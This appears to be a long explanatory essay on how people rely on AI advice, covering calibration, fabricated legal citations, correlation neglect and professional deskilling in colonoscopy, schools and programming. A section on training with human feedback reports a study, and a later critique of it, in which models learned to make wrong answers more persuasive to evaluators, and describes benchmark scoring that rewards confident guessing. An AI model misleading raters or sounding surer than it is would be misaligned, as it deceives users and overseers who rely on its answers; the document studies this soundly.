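| Verdicts disagreed but hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% | 15.0 points |
| Verdicts disagreed and shown | 69.4% | 53.3% | 16.1 points |

People who saw the separate verdicts followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling when it was right. This increase came entirely from cars on which the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, people who saw them behaved like people who hadn't.

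Agreement was understandably persuasive. If two assessors are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, each has 3 to 1 odds of being right. When they agree, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so their shared verdict is 90% likely to be right. But here the same model produced both verdicts, so they could share the same mistakes. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied made a similar error when they treated an AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen.

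The participants had some reason to make this inference, though. Agreement may well predict accuracy in a real system, and nobody told them that it didn't in this experiment. They also couldn't find out for themselves, because they never learned whether their answers were right. The experiment shows that people will rely on agreement even when it doesn't predict accuracy, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to rely on it elsewhere.

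Showing the separate verdicts raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Any such gain comes from participants following the AI more often, since they got about 64% of the cars right and would have got 75% right by following every recommendation.

Written explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points. People followed a larger share of the right advice but caught no more of the errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest that both the explanations and the separate verdicts described how the AI had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car.

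Readers may do better with evidence they can check themselves. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied people who judged whether an AI had extracted information correctly from documents. Participants had the full source text, selected passages or an explanation written by a language model. Explanations allowed quick judgments but made people less likely to detect errors, and the study found preliminary evidence that complex answers made this worse.

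### Court filings that misuse real cases

Lawyers who use AI to write court documents can look up the cases they cite. A search will find nothing if the AI has invented a case, but if it has attached an invented quotation to a real case, the search will find the case, and a hurried lawyer may stop there. To discover the error, she has to open the judgment and look for the quotation.

The best-known early ruling on AI errors in court, *Mata v. Avianca* from June 2023, involved citations to cases that did not exist. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, lists ten invented authorities from that case in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his public database of such rulings.

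The filing in *R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, on which the UK's Upper Tribunal ruled in November 2025, was more mixed. Charlotin lists one invented authority and four misrepresented ones, and gives the outcome as a referral to the legal profession's regulator. Someone who checked only that each case existed would have caught the invented one and missed the other four. Charlotin marks the use of AI as "implied", so some of the mistakes may have been the lawyer's own.

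UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one American state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Checking accuracy takes much longer than checking existence, because someone has to compare the filing with the text of each judgment.

People who write about AI for a living also miss invented quotations. Axios reports that *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on reality, contained several invented or misattributed quotations, and that a journalist who covered AI lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI had made up.

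The database contained 116 known court cases in May 2025, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill.

These totals can't show how often lawyers file false citations. As Willison points out, the database includes a case only when a legal decision confirms that someone submitted false AI material. An analysis by Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, warns that even its sample of American lawyers' cases from the database was incomplete and went out of date almost immediately. Leaving aside mistakes in the list itself, the total is the product of four quantities:

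cases in the database = documents drafted with AI × share of drafts with a false citation × share of those that the lawyer files uncorrected × share of those that a court confirms

The third quantity is the lawyers' *b*. More lawyers using AI or more judges looking for errors could explain the total's nearly nineteenfold rise, even if *b* stayed the same or fell. Calculating *b* from the total requires knowing the other three quantities.

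UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found that AI tools made specifically for legal research gave false information in 17% to 33% of cases. The researchers could calculate this rate because they knew how many questions they had asked, but it measures the tools' answers before any lawyer has read them.

The database probably also understates the share of misused real cases, because courts are less likely to notice them. Suppose courts confirm half of the filings that cite invented cases but only one in twenty of those that misquote real ones. If the database contained 100 of each, the actual totals would be 200 filings with invented cases and 2,000 with misquoted real ones.

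To estimate how many false quotations reach the courts, researchers would have to draw a random sample of court filings and compare every quotation with the judgment it supposedly comes from. To learn how many false quotations lawyers caught before filing, they would also need the AI's original drafts.

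## How sure the model is and how sure its reader becomes

A lawyer checking an AI-drafted filing would save time if she knew which quotations were most likely to be false, but she can tell little from the wording. Readers normally see only the words, while the model also calculates a probability for each possible next word as it writes. In tests, these probabilities tend to be higher when the answer is right.

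### From a probability to a sentence to a reader

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a made-up question with four possible answers, of which A is correct. The model gives answer C a 46% probability of being right, which is its *internal probability*. It then writes an explanation that presents C as the answer, and the certainty of that wording is its *expressed confidence*. A reader of the explanation thinks C is 95% likely to be right, which is the *reader's confidence*.

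For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the model's internal probability from the numbers it assigns to the letters A to D. For an open question, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability it assigns to the word "true". They can also ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer.

An ordinary user can only ask the model how sure it is, which usually gives worse information than the model's internal probabilities. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that these probabilities follow accuracy more closely from question to question than the percentages models state when asked. The stated percentages also tend to be too high.

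### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers and colleagues compare the model's internal probabilities with the reader's confidence in two ways. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely each matches the model's accuracy. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. Four invented answers can illustrate both gaps.

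| Answer | Internal probability | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 90% |
| Right | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong | 70% | 88% |
| Wrong | 40% | 82% |

The model is right half the time, but its internal probabilities average 65%, 15 points too high. The reader's confidence averages 85%, 35 points too high. The calibration gap is the difference between these two errors, 20 points.

The AUC measures discrimination here, as it did for the bail risk scores. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The model's internal probability is higher for the right answer in three of the four pairs, so its AUC is 0.75. The reader's confidence is higher for the right answer in two, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The discrimination gap is the difference, 0.25.

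The reader's average confidence could match the model's accuracy without helping her tell which answers are wrong. This would happen if she became 35 points less sure of every answer. Similarly, a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

### How far off the readers were

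In the two main experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 American adults each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw short trivia questions, answered by a small version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the model's internal probability.

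The calibration measure sorts the ratings into bands, compares confidence with accuracy inside each band, and averages the differences. This is stricter than comparing overall averages because overconfidence in some answers can't cancel out underconfidence in others. In the first experiment, participants read the models' default explanations.

| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: readers | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: readers |
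|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, small version | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever model's answers they read. Their calibration varied much more, and on the trivia questions it was almost as good as the model's. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about an academic topic were no better at judging answers about it.

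Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' internal probabilities varied widely, so the set contained more doubtful answers than usual. This could make readers look overconfident if they expected the models to do as well as they normally do. But it doesn't explain why PaLM 2's readers had the largest calibration error, since PaLM 2 was about as accurate on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%). The objection also doesn't apply to the discrimination scores, because they don't depend on how confident readers are overall.

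### Longer explanations and more doubtful wording

The second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and contained only the answer and the opening phrase.

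Readers were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at judging whether it was right. Their discrimination score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest ones. These readers mostly lacked the knowledge to check the extra material, and they seem to have taken the length itself as a sign that the answer was right.

The opening phrases also affected participants' confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure" and highest after "I am sure". At this stage the phrases contained no information about accuracy, because the experiment paired each question with every phrase.

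Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the phrases had matched the model's internal probabilities. They kept only the ratings where the two matched, such as when a reader saw "I am not sure" and the model's probability was low. In these ratings, calibration error was 15.0 points for GPT-3.5, 22.5 for PaLM 2 and 11.1 for the small GPT-4o. Discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, closing roughly a third to two-thirds of the gap.

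This was a simulation in which nobody used a system whose wording followed its internal probability, so it can't show whether people would come to rely on the phrases or start to ignore them. Steyvers and colleagues also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best result from the same data. For GPT-3.5, this meant using "I am not sure" for any probability up to 65%. Other cut-offs still gave an improvement on average, but a smaller one. A further experiment with 81 people and more natural phrasing gave similar results.

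Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also answered each question themselves after reading the explanation. Matching the explanation's wording to the model's probabilities improved their judgments of the model but did not change the accuracy of their own answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

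The model was less accurate than usual in the cases people overruled, so they noticed some weak answers. But with four options and little knowledge of the subject, they couldn't find the right answer. The figures imply that they followed about 86% of right advice (*a*) and 78% of wrong advice (*b*).

### Scores that are too high or too low

Logic puzzles are different, because a person who distrusts the AI's answer can try to solve the puzzle herself. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people logic puzzles with AI advice and a confidence score. Well-calibrated scores raised accuracy by 20%. The 2% rise with miscalibrated scores could be due to chance.

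A high score made people more likely to accept the advice, including when it was wrong. Low scores that understated the AI's accuracy led people to reject correct advice. A score that is too high therefore raises the follow rate *b*, and one that is too low reduces the follow rate *a*.

Participants also found the AI more useful when it displayed high confidence. They valued good calibration too, but a developer who wants satisfied users still has some reason to make a system sound sure. If developers train models on users' approval, this preference could also lead the models to sound more confident.

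### How scoring rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the way developers score models encourages confident errors. Most benchmarks give one mark for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions would get about 100 marks by guessing every time and none by always answering "I don't know". Developers who choose models by their scores will therefore favour the ones that guess.

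They propose deducting marks for wrong answers and telling the model the rule in advance. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*, then

penalty for a wrong answer = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses three marks. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 marks on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 2.6. The film quiz used the same payment rule, with *t* at 50%.

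Scoring of this kind explains why a model would answer when it should decline. The answer's confident tone probably has other causes as well, because a benchmark that checks only the final answer gives "probably Lisbon" the same mark as "certainly Lisbon".

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes of explanations that are too convincing, but they tested neither. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long and detailed ones, so training on their ratings may favour such explanations. The other possible cause is the order in which models write. Once a model has written "The answer is C", the most probable continuation is text that supports C, even if C was only slightly ahead of the alternatives.

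### Training on people's approval

Many developers train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Raters sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, so a model can raise its ratings by being right more often or by making its errors harder to spot.

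In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the outputs of models before and after training on human feedback. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. In another, ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program, which they could run. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often and accepted a much larger share of the wrong ones.

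| Task and source of the predicted ratings | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences about chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests in place of a rater | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later cast doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories short. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. This training could still teach a model to be persuasive, but gave it little chance to learn to be right.

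When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table with the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and cut stories, accuracy returned to near chance, but it no longer fell as the predicted ratings rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, and the older model may explain some of the rest.

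They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human evaluators. The fault was milder in the programming task, where it cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases. They also accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does. But the evaluators did make mistakes, whatever produced the misleading answers. On the story questions, *b* rose by about 24 points while the model's accuracy hardly changed.

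### When the reader and the AI agree

Readers also judge an AI's answer by whether it matches their own. Like the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, they may treat evidence they share with the AI as independent. This mistake is called *correlation neglect*. Amine Bennouna, who works on the problem with researchers at MIT, compares the effect to an echo chamber, according to Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026).

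The group presents its theory in Amin, Bennouna and colleagues' *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) and in Kong, Lyu and colleagues' *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a later paper that includes data. In both, *overlap* is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If a person and an AI are equally good at a task with two possible answers, and each is 80% sure of the same answer, how sure should the person be after learning that they agree?

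| Overlap | Justified confidence | Confidence if she ignores the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 94% |
| Half | 86% | 94% |
| Complete | 80% | 94% |

These figures follow from Kong and colleagues' formulas. With complete overlap, the AI has told her nothing new, and her confidence shouldn't change.

Her answer stays the same in every row, so the mistake doesn't make her less accurate here. It can still do harm if her confidence affects what she does next. A doctor who is 94% sure may skip a test that she would have ordered at 80%.

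Correlation neglect can also reduce accuracy if the AI is weaker than the person. Kong and colleagues work out when this happens for someone who ignores overlap completely. Let *β* be the weight she gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means that she takes it at face value. The AI's advice makes her less accurate if

overlap > 1 − *β* ÷ 2

and the AI's evidence, as a proportion of her own, is worth less than

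(*β* + 2 × overlap − 2) ÷ *β*

If she takes the AI's evidence at face value (*β* = 1) and the overlap is 90%, any AI whose evidence is worth less than 80% of hers makes her less accurate. For example, if she is right 76% of the time alone and the AI is right 67% of the time, she will be right about 75% of the time with its help. Even with complete overlap, someone this accurate loses little more than one percentage point. In this model, correlation neglect increases overconfidence more than it reduces accuracy.

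A rational person would never lose accuracy in this way, because she could give redundant advice less weight. Amin and colleagues therefore conclude that an informative AI can make decisions worse because of how people combine the information.

### What happened with real advice

Kong and colleagues tested the theory on ChatBench, an existing set of experiments with online workers who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They used 2,199 cases in which a worker answered alone, saw an answer from GPT-4o or a small Llama model, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

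| AI | Workers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama | 79.5% | 78.7% |

The difference in the Llama row could be due to chance. Overlap was low, at an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It ranged from about 20% in mathematics to almost nothing in moral reasoning. Workers also gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the weight that a rational person would. At that weight, overlap would have to exceed about 86% before correlation neglect made anyone less accurate, so the theoretical harm was unlikely in this experiment.

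The data also rule out the theory's extreme case, in which people completely ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, but can't show how much of that overlap people notice. Professionals may share more evidence with an AI than online workers do, especially if the AI learned from the same textbooks and records. Radiologists would be a better test, and Kong and colleagues explain how to apply their method to radiologists.

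Some of the low weight that workers gave the AI's evidence may reflect the discrimination gap rather than distrust. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of that evidence by having each model answer a question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right, but the workers saw only one conversation. If its wording didn't reveal how reliable the model was on that question, they couldn't have given the model's strongest answers more weight than its weakest. In an interview, MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy notes a related difficulty, that generative AI gives researchers no natural standard for how far a rational person should change her mind.

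Even so, workers followed GPT-4o too rarely. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule based on both the worker's confidence and the model's. It selected GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. For Llama, the same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, perhaps because workers could see flaws in Llama's reasoning that the rule did not account for.

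### Whether stating uncertainty is enough

If a system displayed a well-calibrated score with every answer, readers would at least know when to be careful. The logic puzzles show that this can help a great deal, and so does the earlier experiment by Li and Steyvers, in which people who received feedback learned to use a score to reject most wrong answers.

A warning that the AI is unsure improves the decision only if the reader has a better option than following its advice. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of the answers it marks as sure and 50% of those it marks as doubtful, with equal numbers of each. A reader who follows all of them is right 70% of the time. If she can answer 60% of the doubtful questions correctly herself, doing so raises this to 75%. If she can answer only 35% of them correctly, she should still follow the AI, and the warning doesn't help her choose an answer. It could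 still help if it led her to ask an expert or put off the decision.

This probably explains why better wording didn't improve the answers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants knew little about the subjects. It may also explain why averages across many studies look disappointing. In a meta-analysis of more than 300 measured effects, quoted in Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, confidence scores and explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. An average like this mixes good confidence scores with bad ones, and people who could answer by themselves with people who couldn't.

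Readers may also understand a score and still give it too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied people who checked facts with an AI's help and found that they responded too little to its predictions, mainly because they overrated their own judgment rather than because they doubted the AI. Displaying the AI's confidence more accurately would not correct that mistake, but showing people how often they themselves are right might.

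A model's confidence score can be well calibrated on one kind of question and misleading on another. Steyvers and Peters describe a small version of GPT-4.1 that researchers trained to state its confidence. On short trivia questions, its calibration error was only 7 points and its discrimination score was 0.83. When such training makes a model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, the improvement carries over only partly to other subjects. Users who have learned to trust the score on trivia would have no obvious way to notice that it was less reliable on, say, tax law.

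## Professionals and students who come to depend on AI

People who doubt an AI's advice can often do the task themselves, but regular use of AI could weaken that ability. Over some years, an organisation's staff might then go from catching many of the system's errors to catching few, even if the software stays the same.

### Using a tool and depending on it

Most people do worse without a tool they are used to, but that alone doesn't make them dependent on it. Suppose an accountant gets 80% of difficult cases right with an AI assistant and 60% without it. If she also got 60% right before she started using it, she has lost nothing. If she used to get 70% right, she now depends on the assistant for some of what she could once do alone.

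A beginner who learns with AI has no earlier unaided performance to compare against. A trainee who gets 60% right unaided might have reached 70% if she had learned without the assistant, but researchers can't tell this from her record alone. They need a comparison group of similar trainees who learned without AI, preferably formed by random assignment.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why lost practice matters to people who oversee machines. Designers automate most of a job and leave the operator the parts they can't automate, including rare but crucial interventions. The operator no longer does the rest of the job every day, so she doesn't practise the skills she needs to intervene. She also must monitor the machine, which is exhausting. Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase the need for training.

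A person using AI has to notice that its advice is wrong before she can correct it, whereas an operator whose machine stops knows that she is needed. Noticing the error often takes the same skill as doing the task.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI arrived

The best-known evidence that professionals can lose skill in this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspected polyps on the live video. Doctors commonly judge the quality of colonoscopies by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

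Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the software.

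| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. Allowing for chance, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 points. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

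Doctors with that much experience are unlikely to forget within three months what a polyp looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people moved their eyes less with AI assistance, as if waiting for the software to mark something. If that is the cause, the doctors lost a habit of searching rather than knowledge, and they might recover that habit quickly.

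In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call *skill reallocation*. Once software reliably detects polyps, doctors may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure what doctors paid attention to, so their results can't show that anything else improved.

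### Other explanations for the fall

The study was observational, and other things changed at these centres besides AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards. The doctors' total workload may have risen less, because they were no longer doing the screening. But the records don't include how long the doctors spent looking, so nobody can check whether they were rushing.

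The patients differed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much less common in younger people. But the share of men rose, and men have more adenomas. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced, almost the same as without the adjustment. They couldn't adjust well for why each patient had come, because the reason was unknown for 37% of patients.

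The results from days when the AI was on also give some reason for doubt. Detection on those days was 25.3%, down from 28.4% before the software arrived, even though such software raised detection by about 8 points on average in randomised trials. A change in patients would lower detection whether the AI was on or off. Lost skill could do so too, but it should matter less when the software is marking polyps. This evidence is weak, since the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be due to chance.

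A comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses in their reply to van de Sande and others. Sánchez also concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

### Later studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The study recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, over 5,013 colonoscopies.

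| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but afterwards their detection rate was not clearly higher or lower than before. It appeared to rise from 31.9% to 36.3% because the mix of doctors doing the examinations changed. Three doctors with below-average rates did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, and the difference nearly disappears in an analysis that accounts for this.

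The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before. The plausible range, from 24% lower to 12% higher, excludes a lasting fall as large as the 31% in Poland.

Both studies may still be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout a study that lasted years, which could hide a loss of skill.

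The measures also differ. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). The doctors there apparently missed mainly less advanced growths, and the Norwegian measure would not count any smaller than 5 millimetres.

Another study is harder to reconcile with the Polish result. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors who did 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. Doctors who started with detection rates of 25% or more continued to improve in the examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Like the doctors in Poland, they were still using AI in other examinations. This study was not randomised either, and ordinary learning over three years could have outweighed some harm from using AI.

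Training with AI may even help doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors.

Later studies have not repeated the fall in unassisted skill found in Poland. The result is still a good reason to measure unassisted skill, but one study is too little evidence to predict how much of it a hospital's staff will lose.

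### School students who practised with a chatbot

Randomised trials have produced stronger evidence about people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI in mathematics lessons. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms. It consisted of four 90-minute sessions.

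Some students practised without AI. Others had an ordinary version of ChatGPT, and a third group had a version that gave hints without directly revealing the answer. All of them later took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the students who had practised without AI:

| Chatbot used in practice | Practice problems solved | Test score |
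|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Version that gave hints | 127% more | about the same |

A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought that both chatbots were helping students learn. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students tried to use the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. The hints largely prevented the harm, presumably because students still had to work out the rest. Students with the hint-giving version solved more than twice as many practice problems as those without AI, but did no better on the test.

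### Programmers who learned a new library

A trial from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar result for adults learning on the job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

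Programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen programmer without AI would outscore a randomly chosen one with AI about 70% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time.

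The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. Everyone in that group completed the second task, whereas four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The group without AI still learned more, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

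How people used the assistant made a large difference. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
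| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. People could apparently use the assistant and still learn if they tried to understand what they were doing. But they chose their own habits, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able. Anthropic does not claim that the habits caused the scores. The school trial gives better evidence that how people use AI matters, because it assigned the two versions of the chatbot at random.

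Using AI to write code doesn't always interfere with learning. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) lists a randomised study in which a code generator helped beginners aged 10 to 17 complete tasks without harming their later coding by hand. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) describes research in which some beginners used generated code to understand the material, while others came to depend on it and did worse unaided. It also cites a review of 58 studies of AI in programming education. About two-thirds of those studies reported that overreliance led to superficial learning.

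The trial with Trio may also have discouraged learning, because the programmers received a flat fee and the researchers told them to work as fast as possible. Someone who expected to use the library for years would have more reason to study it. But Anthropic expects larger effects from newer tools that carry out whole coding tasks on their own, because people can finish the work with even less thought.

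Some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's early pilots were also reluctant to work without AI. In the first pilot, 35% of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite stricter instructions. They may have just wanted to finish quickly, but an employer who bans AI during training could also find trainees using it.

### How lost skill changes the follow rates

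People who can no longer do a task well will probably find it harder to notice when an AI does it badly, so their follow rate for wrong advice, *b*, should rise. In colonoscopy, the software's most dangerous error is leaving a polyp unmarked. A doctor who has stopped searching for polyps herself accepts that error without realizing she has made a decision.

A made-up example shows how this could affect a clinic whose AI is right 90% of the time. At launch, the clinic's doctors follow 95% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, like the hypothetical skilled overruler. Two years later, they follow 60% of wrong advice but otherwise behave the same. The last row shows the result if the clinic also buys a model that is right 93% of the time.

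| | *b* | Final accuracy | Share of all advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 30% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Two years later, same model | 60% | 89.5% | 91.5% |
| Two years later, better model | 60% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

The doctors start out 2.5 points more accurate than the AI and end up slightly less accurate than the same AI working alone. A manager who monitors only the share of advice followed would see it rise by three points and might conclude that the doctors had learned to trust a good tool. If she used the *b* from launch to forecast the effect of the improved model, she would expect final accuracy of about 93.3%, but actual accuracy would be lower than at launch.

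No study described here measured *b* in the same people before and after they lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues looked at examinations done without AI advice, and Shen and Tamkin didn't test whether the programmers would accept faulty code from the assistant. A link between skill loss and *b* is still plausible, because less experienced doctors usually follow wrong advice more often than experienced ones, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in the skill that people need to catch mistakes in AI-written code.

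Experience with a tool could also reduce *b* if people get feedback showing where the tool goes wrong. Either way, an organisation can't rely for years on the follow rate it measured at launch.

The rate could also change without anyone's skills declining. As experienced staff retire, people who learned the job with AI replace them. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised the same concern about new call workers in Allegheny. If new staff never learn to work without the tool, *b* would rise for the whole office.

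### When a lost skill matters

Forgetting how to work without a tool does little practical harm if the tool is always available and never wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine with calculators and autopilots, which people have learned to use safely. Losing the skill becomes dangerous when the tool breaks down, when a doctor moves to a hospital without it, or when its output is wrong. Language models and polyp detectors do make errors, so the loss of skill matters for their users, but how much it matters depends on how frequent and serious those errors are.

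The harm from depending on AI also has to be weighed against the benefit of using the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated this benefit. If doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and then search less carefully when they examine the others without it, AI will seem to help more than it does.

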